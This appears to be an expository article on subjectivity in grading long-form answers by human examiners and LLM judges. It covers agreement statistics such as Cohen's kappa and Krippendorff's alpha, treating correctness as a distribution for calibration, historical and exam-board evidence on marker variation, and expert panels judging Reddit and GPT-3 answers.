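# Subjectivity in grading long-form answers: how human and LLM judgements vary

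## What graders judge and how their agreement is measured

A long-form answer is an answer of a paragraph or more, such as a student's solution to a law exam or a chatbot's reply to a medical question. It can be partly right, and two quite different answers to the same question can both be right, so a grader has to use judgement and cannot just match the answer against a key. Teachers and examiners have always graded such answers, and their marks have always differed. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, now need grades for thousands of long answers, and they get many of those grades from other LLMs, called LLM judges. An LLM judge's grade can differ from an expert's, from another model's, and from the one it gave the same answer earlier. Some of these differences are mistakes, and others arise because competent graders look for different things.

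In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) had two physics experts compare two answers to a Reddit question about how a speaker vibrates at several frequencies at once. One answer said that speakers work like the ocean, where a second wave combines with a regular wave to form a new pattern. The first expert rejected this answer as inaccurate because ocean waves are transverse (the water moves across the direction of travel), while sound waves are longitudinal (the air moves back and forth along it). The second expert preferred it because the ocean analogy made the explanation easy to follow.

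It is hard to say that either expert made a mistake. The analogy holds on the point at issue, since waves of both kinds add up when they meet, so it is debatable whether the answer makes a false statement or just risks suggesting one. Another grader might set both matters aside and object that the answer never explains how a single speaker cone traces out the combined wave, which was the question.

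### Factuality, coherence and comprehensiveness

The first expert complained about factuality, which is whether the statements in the answer are true. The second expert praised coherence, which means that an answer is ordered, consistent and easy to follow. The imagined third grader cares about comprehensiveness, which is whether the answer covers what the question requires. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026), a large collection of people's choices between long answers, uses nearly the same definitions but calls comprehensiveness "completeness".

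Each definition leaves the grader something to decide. Xu and colleagues count an answer as complete if it addresses all aspects of the question or provides all the information needed to clarify it. Questions rarely list their aspects, so the grader has to decide what the answer should cover before checking whether it does. Coherence is just as open to interpretation. In one of two earlier studies that Xu and colleagues draw on, graders were told to treat repetition as the sign of incoherence. In the other, they were asked whether the answer made sense, was easy to follow and came in a logical order. A clear answer that makes every point twice could therefore be judged incoherent in the first study but coherent in the second.

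Studies also use the names of criteria differently. *Investigating Answerability of LLMs for Long-Form Question Answering* (Bhat, Meng and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 grade answers from 0 to 3. Its instructions defined "accuracy" as being satisfactory and complete, so a criterion that sounds as if it concerns only truth also included comprehensiveness. "Factual consistency" required the answer to draw on a passage supplied with the question and contain nothing fabricated.

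That last property is usually called faithfulness, and it is easy to confuse with factuality. If a web page wrongly claims that blood thinners dissolve clots, an answer that repeats the claim is faithful to the page but false. Correcting the claim from the writer's own knowledge would make the answer true but unfaithful. Faithfulness is easier to check because the grader needs only the answer and the source, whereas checking factuality may require expertise or a search. Studies of systems that answer from retrieved documents therefore often measure faithfulness and report it under a heading that mentions facts. Their results apply to factuality only to the extent that the documents are correct and up to date.

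### Scores, choices and checklists

In the most familiar form of grading, a grader scores one answer at a time on a scale. A template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses a single number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity together, so a reader who sees a 6 cannot tell which of the three lowered the score. Separate scores avoid this problem but take more work. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, uses a rubric (written criteria for assigning scores) with ten dimensions, among them the correctness of the result, the issues identified and the organisation of the text. The ten scores are combined using fixed weights into a total out of 100, which is then converted to a grade from 0 to 18 using a table.

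On any scale, graders have to decide for themselves how good an answer must be to earn a given score, unless the rubric defines it. Some choose stricter standards than others. A grader's consistent tendency to score lower or higher than others is called severity, and both people and models have it.

Asking graders to choose the better of two answers removes the effect of their severity, since a harsh grader and a lenient one can still prefer the same answer. It also removes information about how good either answer is, because both could be bad. When one answer is more accurate and the other clearer, graders must decide which quality matters more, and the two physics experts disagreed about this. The order in which the answers appear can also sway a judge, so Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, show each pair in both orders and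 average the two results.

The third form, the checklist, breaks the judgement into yes-or-no questions. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, use checklists to grade reports on security weaknesses in a cloud computing account; one check is whether the report recommends disabling anonymous access. Each check leaves a grader less room for judgement than a ten-point scale does, but someone must still decide which checks to include and how to combine the results into a verdict. Under the strictest rule, an answer passes only if every check gets a "yes". Asgari and colleagues point out that if ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of correct answers, independently of one another, only $0.95^{10}$, about 60%, of correct answers pass, although no single check looks unreasonable. A more lenient rule might allow one "no", or add up points for each "yes".

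### What an LLM judge receives and returns

An LLM judge is typically a general-purpose language model with a prompt that sets it to grading. Chen and colleagues write it as a function:

$$J(I, C) = (e, z)$$

The instruction $I$ contains the original question and specifies the form of judgement wanted, and may include a rubric, a reference answer or other material. The content $C$ is the answer to be graded or the answers to be compared. The model returns text that normally includes an explanation $e$ and a judgement $z$, which is a score, a preference or a ranking. A program then extracts $z$ from the text.

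A typical grading prompt, from *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026), contains the question, the answer, a rubric for one quality, and instructions to grade strictly by that rubric, writing feedback first and then an integer score from 0 to 4. Because a language model generates text from left to right, the score can depend on the written feedback only if the feedback comes first.

A reference answer, written or approved by an expert, gives the judge something to check against. This helps most with factuality, where an LLM judge may lack the knowledge to spot an error. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), the judge receives the question, the answer and a reference, and returns 0 for no match, 2 for a partial match or 4 for an exact match. It does this twice, with the answer and reference in a different order each time. The program divides each score by 4 and averages the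 two, so a 2 and a 4 become 0.75. A mean of 0.5 is ambiguous because it can come from two partial matches or from a 0 and a 4. A long answer can also be correct in ways that differ from the reference, so a judge that marks down every difference is grading similarity to the reference rather than correctness.

Self-consistency is how far a grader, human or model, repeats its own grades. A model can grade the same prompt differently on a second run because the software that runs it often picks each next word by weighted chance. Inter-rater agreement is how far different graders give the same answer the same grade, and the statistics for it need careful interpretation.

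### Percent agreement and kappa

Suppose that graders A and B each mark the same ten answers for comprehensiveness, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Grader B | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

They differ on answers 3 and 5 and match on the other eight, so their percent agreement is 80%. The trouble with this figure is that two people who never read the answers would also match now and then. Cohen's kappa subtracts the matches that chance would produce:

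$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.80, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if each grader had assigned marks at random but kept the same number of each. Grader A gave three 5s, four 4s and three 3s. Grader B gave two 5s, six 4s and two 3s. By chance, both would give a 5 with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, a 4 with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and a 3 with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so $P_e$ = 0.36. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) = 0.69, which means the graders achieved 69% of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

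Many studies use Landis and Koch's scale to describe kappa in words, with 0.41 to 0.60 as "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial". The kappa value is more informative than these labels, and Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) call such cut-offs somewhat arbitrary in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*.

Plain kappa counts grades of 4 and 5 as the same amount of disagreement as grades of 1 and 5. Weighted kappa counts larger gaps more heavily, so a two-point gap counts twice as much as a one-point gap with linear weights and four times as much with quadratic weights. Both disagreements in the table are one point wide, so weighting raises kappa from 0.69 to 0.74 (linear) or 0.80 (quadratic). Two studies that report "kappa" may differ by that much on identical grades if they use different weights.

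Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two graders, and Fleiss' kappa is used for larger panels. Fleiss' kappa starts with the share of pairs of graders who match on each answer. If three graders give an answer 5, 5 and 4, one of the three pairs matches, so agreement on that answer is 1/3. The average over all answers is the observed agreement, and the agreement expected by chance is calculated from how common each grade is in the whole pool. Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of grades for every answer, which real panels often don't provide.

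Krippendorff's alpha copes with gaps. It counts disagreement instead of agreement. If $D_o$ stands for how much the graders actually disagree, and $D_e$ for how much they would disagree by chance, then

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Alpha works with any number of graders, and the analyst chooses how to measure the distance between two grades, such as same or different, or the squared difference. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these statistics, equates alpha with Cohen's kappa when two graders sort every answer into unordered categories. The two are close but not identical, because alpha estimates chance agreement from both graders' pooled marks. For the table above, alpha is 0.70 and kappa is 0.69 when grades are counted only as same or different.

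### High grades and harsh graders

Graders A and B then score ten stronger answers. A gives every answer a 5 except answer 2, which gets a 4. B gives every answer a 5 except answer 7, which gets a 4. They again match on eight answers out of ten. But each gave a 5 to nine of the ten answers, so they would match by chance with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = −0.11, slightly worse than chance, even though the two graders were never more than a point apart.

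Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, it appears when one outcome is very common or when at least one rater leans heavily towards it. Kowalska and colleagues illustrate the size of the effect with two examiners who checked the left eyes of 60 dogs to judge whether each dog was fit to breed. The examiners agreed on 53 dogs, 52 of them a "yes", but kappa was only 0.18. When the researchers altered the data so that the 53 agreements split into 27 "yes" and 26 "no", kappa rose to 0.77. The same effect occurs in grades of text. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, ratings of the form of summaries matched exactly 78.6% of the time and were never more than one point apart, yet kappa was −0.11.

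A low kappa of this kind is still informative. Graders who give almost all 5s have had little chance to show that they can tell weaker answers from stronger ones, and in the batch of strong answers, no answer received the lower grade from both A and B. But a low kappa alone doesn't show that their marks were far apart. Judging that also requires the percent agreement and the spread of grades.

Correlation measures whether two graders' marks rise and fall together. Pearson's r measures how closely the pairs of marks follow a straight line, from −1 to 1, and Spearman's rho does the same for the rank order. For the ten answers in the table, r is 0.82. Suppose a third grader, C, gives each of the same answers exactly one point less than A did. The correlation between A and C is 1, although they never give the same mark and their kappa is −0.32. Han and colleagues object to validating LLM judges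 by correlation alone because it would not reveal that a judge was consistently too harsh or too lenient. Converting scores into preferences would not reveal this either, because C ranks every pair of answers as A does.

Mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between two sets of marks regardless of direction, shows the difference. It is 0.2 points between A and B and a full point between A and C. Checking whether the gap comes from severity also requires the signed mean difference. A value of −1 shows that C is harsher throughout, whereas a grader who marked a point too high as often as a point too low would have the same absolute error but a mean difference of zero. The error also depends on the scale, since one point is a quarter of the range from 1 to 5 but an eighteenth of the German law scale.

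Before computing any of these figures, researchers often merge several human grades into a pooled label (the mean, median or majority grade) and compare the LLM judge with that. Pooling discards how much the humans disagreed. The correctness distribution, which is the share of grades at each score level, would preserve this information. Researchers also choose whether to compare grades one answer at a time (answer-level) or to compare averages over all of a system's answers (system-level). This choice can completely change how accurate a judge appears. For example, a judge that marks half of a system's answers one point too high and the other half one point too low gets the system's average exactly right, even though every individual grade is wrong.

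## The argument for treating correctness as a distribution

The case for keeping the whole correctness distribution comes from work on calibration. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Users can then decide which answers to trust and which to check. This definition works for questions like "What is the capital of Australia?", where an answer is either right or wrong. *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to answers that can be partly right and that graders may mark differently.

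### Two meanings of "70% correct"

Suppose a model explains in three paragraphs why the sky is blue and adds the figure 70%. This could mean that the model is 70% sure the explanation is completely correct, or that it is sure the explanation is 70% correct. A reader has reason to get a second opinion in the first case, and to look for what is wrong or missing in the second.

Huang and colleagues find both meanings too narrow. The chance that an answer is completely correct doesn't show how good the answer is if it falls short, and a predicted degree of correctness doesn't show how sure the model is of that prediction. They therefore replace the single number with a confidence for every level of correctness. A model might be 10% confident that the explanation of the sky deserves 2 out of 5, 60% confident that it deserves 3, and 30% confident that it deserves 4.

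They also describe the answer's correctness as a distribution, to allow for both partial correctness and graders who weigh an answer's qualities differently. Only the differences between graders require a distribution, since a single score, such as 3.5 out of 5, can already show that an answer is partly right.

A single number may be enough when a program can do the scoring. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) treats a model's confidence as its predicted degree of correctness on tasks with partial credit, such as writing code to pass a set of tests. Other researchers divide the answer into pieces. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) uses tasks whose answers split into units that are known in advance to be right or wrong. For one simple confidence measure, calibration error grew from about 0.2 near the beginning of an answer to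 more than 0.5 near the end. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains models to attach a suitable confidence to each claim.

Splitting an answer into claims works well for judging factuality, because most individual claims are either true or false. It helps much less with the other two qualities, because an answer whose claims are all true can still ramble or leave out half of what the question required. Someone has to judge how much those flaws matter.

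### From repeated grades to a distribution

For the answer $A_i$ to question $i$, Huang and colleagues define the correctness distribution as

$$P_{T_i}(s) = \Pr(A_i \text{ is } s \text{ correct})$$

where $s$ is a level of correctness. In theory $s$ could be any value from 0% to 100%. In practice they use whole scores from 0 to 5, because people tend to judge more accurately with a few fixed ratings, and then divide by 5, so a 4 becomes 0.8. They estimate the probabilities by having a grader score the same answer $N$ times and counting the results:

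$$P_{T_i}(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(g_{ij} = s)$$

Here $g_{ij}$ is the $j$-th grade, and the term in the sum is 1 if that grade equals $s$ and 0 otherwise. The estimate is the share of grades at each level.

Two answers with five grades each show what an average leaves out.

| | Grades 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | Grades 5, 5, 3, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 3 |
| Variance (dividing by $N-1$) | 0 | 4 |
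| Share of grades at 4 or above | 0% | 40% |
| Share of grades at 1 or below | 0% | 40% |

If a medical website published only answers that scored at least 4, the answer with five 3s would be rejected no matter who graded it. The other answer would be accepted by two of its five graders. Its mean of 3 also describes their opinions poorly, since only one of them gave it a 3.

Even the mean and the share of high grades together can miss something. The grades 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 also average 3 and also include 40% at 4 or above, but they are spread evenly over the scale, while 5, 5, 3, 1, 1 comes mostly from two opposed camps. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, measure this with an opposition index:

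$$2 \cdot \min(P_{\text{low}}, P_{\text{high}}) \cdot (1 - P_{\text{mid}})$$

The three probabilities are the shares of low, high and middle grades. With 0 and 1 as low and 4 and 5 as high, the index is 0.64 for the two camps, 0.24 for the even spread and 0 for the five 3s. Such splits occur in the ratings of offensive language that Zhang and Çöltekin studied. Three people gave a joke about Donald Trump and fake news a 0 ("not offensive"), and three gave it a 2 ("offensive"). The mean is 1 ("maybe"), which none of the six chose.

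### Comparing a model's confidence with the grades

To test calibration, Huang and colleagues also needed a confidence distribution from the model that wrote the answer. In one method, the model graded its own answer ten times without seeing a reference answer. In another, it answered the same question ten times, and the researchers measured how similar the first answer was to each of the others.

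The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error (ECE), is the average gap between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are right. Huang and colleagues calculate such a gap for each score and combine the gaps in a measure called ECE-M:

$$\text{ECE}(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\big|\Pr(Y = s \mid h(A,s)) - h(A,s)\big|\,\big]$$

$$\text{ECE-M} = \sum_{s} \Pr(Y = s)\,\text{ECE}(s)$$

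Here $h(A,s)$ is the model's confidence that answer $A$ deserves score $s$, and $Y$ is the score the answer receives. The weights $\Pr(Y = s)$ make common scores count for more, and a perfect result is zero.

Suppose that every answer in a dataset receives the grades 5, 5, 3, 1 and 1, and that the model always puts 50% on a 5, 30% on a 3 and 20% on a 1. The gaps are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, so ECE-M is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.14. A model that always puts 100% on a 3 matches the mean exactly, but its ECE-M is 0.48 because its predictions don't reflect the spread of the grades.

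ECE-M ignores the distance between scores, though. If a model assigns the correct probabilities to 5 and 3 but moves the 40% that belongs on 1, its ECE-M is 0.16 whether that 40% goes to 2 or to 4. ECE-M also gives no weight to scores that never occur, so a model that puts all its probability on 0 for every answer gets 0.36, which is better than the 0.48 it would get for putting it all on the correct mean.

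Something similar happened in the experiments on ASQA, a set of factual questions whose correct answer depends on how they are interpreted, so a good reply has to explain the ambiguity. A baseline that put most of its confidence on the lowest score had an ECE-M of 28.2%, slightly better than the 29.0% for models that graded themselves repeatedly. Yet the baseline was useless for picking out good answers. Huang and colleagues therefore report two further measures: the correlation between expected confidence and expected correctness, and a score for how well a model selects answers above a threshold. Both reduce each answer's grades to their mean, so neither can test the shape of the answer's correctness distribution.

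ECE-M cannot fully test it either. For example, every grader might score one answer 5 and another answer 1. A model that cannot tell the two answers apart would put 50% on a 5 and 50% on a 1 for both. Across the two answers, half of the grades are 5s and half are 1s, so ECE-M is zero, even though the graders agree completely about each answer. ECE-M therefore cannot distinguish the model's uncertainty about which answer is better from disagreement among graders.

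Experiments by Huang and colleagues show that a distribution expresses a model's confidence better than a single number. When they measured the similarity between answers by word overlap and averaged the results, the calibration error (ECE-M) on ASQA was 35.9%. Keeping the separate values as a distribution lowered it to 28.8%. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the best answers to the ASQA questions but was the worst calibrated of the five models, with an ECE-M of 26.7% against 14.3% for the much smaller Llama-3-8b. These results concern a model's confidence in its own answers, so showing how much grades vary requires separate evidence.

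### What the human check tested

GPT-4 graded answers on three of the four datasets. To test whether its grades could reasonably replace human ones, Huang and colleagues had three people score 75 answers from ASQA and 75 from ELI5, a collection of questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The annotators had a reference answer as a guide and could use a search engine. The researchers averaged the three scores for each answer and compared the averages with GPT-4's scores and with an automatic metric for each dataset. The ASQA metric checks whether the expected short answers appear word for word, and the ELI5 metric checks whether the answer contains the claims in the reference.

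| Dataset | Grades from | Correlation with mean human score | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | GPT-4 | 76.2% | 12.9% |
| ASQA | Automatic metric | 47.8% | 43.0% |
| ELI5 | GPT-4 | 71.5% | 9.1% |
| ELI5 | Automatic metric | 42.9% | 52.0% |

GPT-4 was clearly the better substitute. Its average error on the scale from 0 to 5 was about 0.6 points for ASQA and less than half a point for ELI5. The human graders agreed with each other less on ELI5, where the questions are more open-ended. Huang and colleagues take this as further evidence that the correctness of a long answer should be treated as a distribution.

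The check doesn't fully support that conclusion. It used the average human score, so it tested whether GPT-4 matched the centre of the distribution but not its shape. If the three people gave an answer 5, 3 and 1 and GPT-4 gave it 3 every time, GPT-4 would match the human average exactly but show none of the disagreement.

GPT-4 also graded each ASQA and ELI5 answer only three times, so the estimated share at any score could only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If the true distribution were 40% 5s, 20% 3s and 40% 1s, three grades would include no 5 in 22% of cases ($0.6^3$). On two other datasets, each answer got only one score, so the "distribution" was a single point. GPT-4 graded news summaries once because most scores were close to 0.8, and the researchers used an automatic score for questions that call for a list.

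More repeats would make the estimate steadier, but running one model again is different from asking another expert. Newton (2008) draws a similar distinction for human examiners in *Recognising the error of our ways*, which lists several possible meanings of an exam script's "true value". It could be the average mark if the principal examiner marked the script many times, the average over all the examiners whom that person trained, or the average over many such groups, each with a different principal examiner. Three runs of GPT-4 are most like one principal examiner marking a script three times. Using several models would be more like using a group of examiners, though not necessarily a group of human ones.

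Agreement may also be lower on ELI5 because its scoring criteria differ from ASQA's. To score a 5, an ASQA answer must be factually accurate and fully resolve the question's ambiguity, whereas an ELI5 answer must be accurate, clear and also "captivating and memorable". People may disagree more about what is captivating than about what is accurate, even when the question has a definite answer. Since each grader gave one overall score, the results can't show whether factuality, coherence or the openness of the questions caused the extra disagreement.

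Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their framework assumes a target distribution exists, and they expect both GPT-4 and human annotators to have more trouble capturing it as tasks become more subjective. Their mathematics works for any set of grades, so it doesn't settle the older question of whether the spread in those grades is worth keeping.

### Edgeworth's true mark

The economist and statistician Francis Ysidro Edgeworth treated marks as a distribution as early as 1888. In passages that Newton quotes, Edgeworth observed that if one competent examiner gives a piece of work 20 marks out of 30, another might give it 19 or 21. The marks from many examiners form a curve shaped like a gendarme's hat, with most marks near the middle. But Edgeworth regarded the central mark as the true one and the deviations as errors, just as we find an object's weight by averaging imperfect measurements.

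In *Problems in Probabilities* (1890), Edgeworth defined the true mark as the mean of the marks that an indefinite number of equally competent examiners would give. He also estimated how much real examiners disagreed. When 28 "highly competent" examiners marked the same piece of Latin prose, the typical gap between two examiners' marks was 20% of the average mark. The gap was 15% for school papers in geometry and history and 28% for English composition.

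The composition figure came from two examiners who marked the same 400 pieces. One gave about 20 marks more than the other on average, against a mean mark of 227. Edgeworth removed this constant difference in severity before arriving at the 28%, because it affected all candidates equally and so did not change their order.

To justify treating judgements like measurements, he asked 96 people to guess his weight. Their average guess matched his actual weight, 10 stone 11 pounds (about 68 kg). He then asked 80 people how many five-pound notes weighed as much as a sovereign, a gold coin. The correct answer was 6, but half of them guessed about 50 or more, and one guessed 20,000.

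The banknote question shows where the analogy fails. Averaging recovers the truth if people are as likely to guess too high as too low, but here most of them guessed far too high. Likewise, if most graders share a misconception about a fact, their grades will cluster around the wrong score, and more graders of the same kind won't help. A correctness distribution therefore describes what graders think of an answer, which can differ from whether its claims are true. Latin prose had no independent scale of quality against which to check the average, and Edgeworth had defined the average as the true mark, so no observation could have proved it wrong.

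### The "definitive" grade in exams

England's exams regulator, Ofqual, has studied the same question using real exam marks. Its 2018 report, *Marking consistency metrics*, by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, estimated how often candidates receive the "definitive" grade, the one they would get from senior examiners' marks. Senior examiners mark some answers first, and exam boards secretly mix these into each examiner's work. The report used 16.4 million pairs of marks from these answers and a smaller number of double-marked ones.

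For each question, Rhead and colleagues calculated the average and spread of the differences from the definitive mark. Assuming the differences on separate questions were independent, they combined these figures to estimate how far a candidate's total might move. They then used a normal distribution to estimate the chance that the total would stay within the same grade boundaries, and averaged this chance over the marks candidates had actually received.

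The chance of receiving the definitive grade ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. Ofqual's *11 things we know about marking and 2 things we don't …yet* (2019) gives averages of about 0.96 for mathematics and 0.55 to 0.6 for history, English language and English literature. The chance of a grade within one step of the definitive grade was above 0.95 in every qualification. All these figures depend on the grade boundaries as well as the marking. A one-mark difference changes the grade only near a boundary, so the same marking would give a lower figure in a subject with narrower grades.

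Critics have treated every departure from the definitive grade as a mistake. *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, from the Higher Education Policy Institute, calculates that only about 20 of every 100 candidates who take A levels in English language, English literature and history get all three grades right. Beth Black, Ofqual's research director, argues that differences between examiners need not be errors. If an essay falls between showing "clear knowledge" and "detailed knowledge", she writes, some examiners may give it 7 and others 8.

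Rhead and colleagues note that the probability of receiving any legitimate grade would be higher than the published figures. The difference is impossible to calculate because the exam boards' systems record only one definitive mark for each answer. The subject figures are also old, and the critic Dennis Sherwood points out that Ofqual has published them only once.

Ofqual's position falls between the two readings, because it accepts some disagreement over marks as legitimate but still tries to reduce it. When a student asks for a review, the exam board has to correct a wrong mark but should not replace one legitimate mark with another. Ofqual also wants boards to narrow the range of plausible marks through better mark schemes and training.

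### Error or information

Machine learning researchers have had much the same dispute about training data. They often pay several people, called annotators, to label each item, and then keep the majority label. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty challenged this practice in 2015, arguing that "disagreement is not noise but signal" (quoted in *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth*, 2025). When annotators disagree about an item, the item itself may be ambiguous. In 2022 Barbara Plank gave such differences the neutral name "human label variation" and argued that they matter for collecting data and for training and evaluating models.

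Much of the evidence comes from a task in which people read a short text and decide whether a statement follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. According to *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski found that disagreement persists as more people give their judgement, so bad luck with a few annotators can't fully explain it. Many people could still be misreading the same sentence in the same way.

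*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether missing information caused annotators to disagree. Five annotators judged 225 statements, first against the caption of a photograph and later against the photograph itself. The photograph contained more detail, but disagreement fell for only 63 statements and rose for 85. The annotators were also fairly sure of themselves when they disagreed. When they split three to two in judging from captions, their average confidence was 4.7 out of 6, compared with 5.4 when all five agreed.

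This suggests that people often disagree because they interpret things differently, not because they are guessing, though confidence doesn't make them right. Riedler and colleagues also found that in 157 of 850 pairs of judgements they examined, an annotator gave the caption and the photograph the same label but for different reasons. A distribution of labels would miss this difference. Two graders who both give an answer a 3 may likewise have quite different complaints about it.

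Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim for treating disagreement as information. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, they argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their labels is the correct target for a model, not just a noisy estimate of a hidden true label. They trained small classifiers on sentence pairs, polite and impolite text, and ambiguous images, using either the majority label or the full distribution. Training on the distribution raised accuracy on the sentence pairs from 51.8% to 55.3% and made no significant difference to accuracy on the other two tasks. It also brought the models' predictions 13% to 32% closer to the annotators' distribution on the measure they used.

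As expected, the models trained on the distribution matched it more closely. More interestingly, they also better predicted which items annotators would disagree on. On the sentence pairs, the correlation between the models' uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement rose from 0.13 to 0.28. Disagreement is therefore at least partly predictable from the item. But this is consistent with both sides of the dispute, because difficult items produce mistakes as well as legitimate differences of opinion.

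A better way to separate the two is to have the same person grade the same answer again. For a single answer, the variance of the grades has two parts:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{variance between graders} + \text{variance within graders}$$

The variance within graders is how much each person's grades fluctuate when they repeat the task. The variance between graders is how much their long-run averages differ. Only the variance between graders can reflect lasting differences of opinion, although it also includes differences in severity and mistakes that a grader makes every time.

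The variance within graders can be large. United Press Association's *Chance of Pass*, a news report from 1935, describes a test in which 14 experienced examiners re-marked 15 school scripts that had all received the same official mark. The examiners gave them more than 40 different marks. When they marked the scripts again 12 to 19 months later, they changed their verdict of fail, pass or credit in 92 of 210 cases, or 44%. Many of the original disagreements can't have reflected settled opinions, because the examiners later changed their own verdicts.

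Edgeworth reports a smaller example in which a teacher, Sophie Bryant, marked forty geometry papers twice, some weeks apart. Her two marks typically differed by 12%, while the gap between different examiners in school geometry and history was 15%. If the papers were comparable, which is uncertain, about 64% of the variance ($12^2 / 15^2$) was present even with a single examiner.

This is a problem for Huang and colleagues' estimate because GPT-4 was the only grader. All of the spread in its grades for an answer is therefore variance within a grader, which is the hardest kind to defend as a difference of opinion. GPT-4 might still apply different people's standards on different runs, since it learned from the writing of many people. Testing this would require comparing its full range of grades with that of a human panel.

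### When one grade is enough

Someone who accepts that disagreement is informative may still want a single grade, because a university has to either admit an applicant or turn them down. In a passage that Newton quotes, Michael Cresswell argued in 1986 that the observed grade is the best estimate of a candidate's true grade, however large the margin of error, so selectors who take grades at face value will make the most correct decisions in the long run.

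*Truth Inference at Scale* (Li, Rubinstein and Cohn, 2019) compared majority voting with more elaborate ways of inferring a hidden true label from several annotators. With at least five labels for each item and mostly careful annotators, majority voting beat most of the elaborate methods. This supports pooling labels by majority vote where a true label exists, but it can't show that one exists for the clarity of an explanation.

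How much information is lost by reducing an answer's grades to a single grade depends on how that grade will be used. Suppose one answer receives grades of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 3, and another receives 5, 5, 3, 1 and 1. Both average 3, so they contribute equally to a system's average score, and nothing is lost if the aim is to compare system averages. A rule that accepts only answers graded 4 or above instead requires the chance that an answer reaches that threshold, which is 0% for the first answer and 40% for the second. That chance is also a single number, but calculating it requires the distribution of grades.

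Whether to treat correctness as a distribution also depends on the purpose of the grading. *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) distinguishes a prescriptive view, which assumes one correct label, from a descriptive view, which allows several valid ones. An exam board has good reason to take the prescriptive view because its examiners need to apply a common standard. The descriptive view is more useful to a developer who wants to know how different readers will receive a chatbot's explanation.

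Researchers can preserve disagreement between graders and still discard poor grades. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) presents CrowdTruth, an alternative to both majority voting and expert labels that includes a way to identify annotators who do poor work. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses information about annotators' backgrounds to filter out noise while keeping systematic differences between groups. On artificial data with known true labels, which real long-form answers lack, its method recovered those labels better than traditional pooling did.

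Another compromise is to decide for each question whether to use a single correct answer or a distribution. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer, 2025) collected human answers to five questions about each of 300 TikTok posts. It used the majority answer as the truth for questions where Krippendorff's alpha was at least 0.667, and compared models with the full distribution of human answers for the rest. People agreed well on whether a post was political (alpha 0.81) but much less on whether it was intolerant (0.48). If graders of long-form answers agreed on factuality but not on coherence, the same approach could give each answer a single grade for factuality and a distribution for coherence.

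A fixed threshold for alpha has a weakness, however, because the kappa paradox affects alpha too. Graders A and B gave the ten strong answers almost entirely 5s, yet alpha for those answers is −0.06, so the two graders would count as divided under Ruiz and colleagues' rule.

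## Panels of experts grading the same answers

The simplest way to find out how much competent graders differ is to give several of them the same answers. Xu and colleagues, whose two physicists disagreed about the ocean analogy, did this with experts in seven fields. The answers came from Reddit users and GPT-3. The results are poor evidence of how good today's models are, because GPT-3 is long out of date, but they are still useful evidence of how experts choose between long answers.

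### Choosing between Reddit and GPT-3

The researchers gave 35 candidates from the freelancing site Upwork a paid trial and kept 13. Each had at least a bachelor's degree and some work experience in their field. Biology and history had three experts each, physics and economics had two each, and chemistry, law and computing had one each.

Each field had 20 questions, and each question came with two answers. In 75 of the 140 pairs, one answer was a popular Reddit reply and the other came from GPT-3. In the other 65, both came from Reddit, and one had more upvotes. The experts chose the better answer overall and explained their choice in a paragraph, which took them 15 to 30 minutes per question.

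This produced 260 judgements, but only the four fields with more than one expert could show any disagreement.

| Field | Experts | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| History | 3 | 0.65 |
| Biology | 3 | 0.52 |
| Physics | 2 | 0.50 |
| Economics | 2 | 0.40 |

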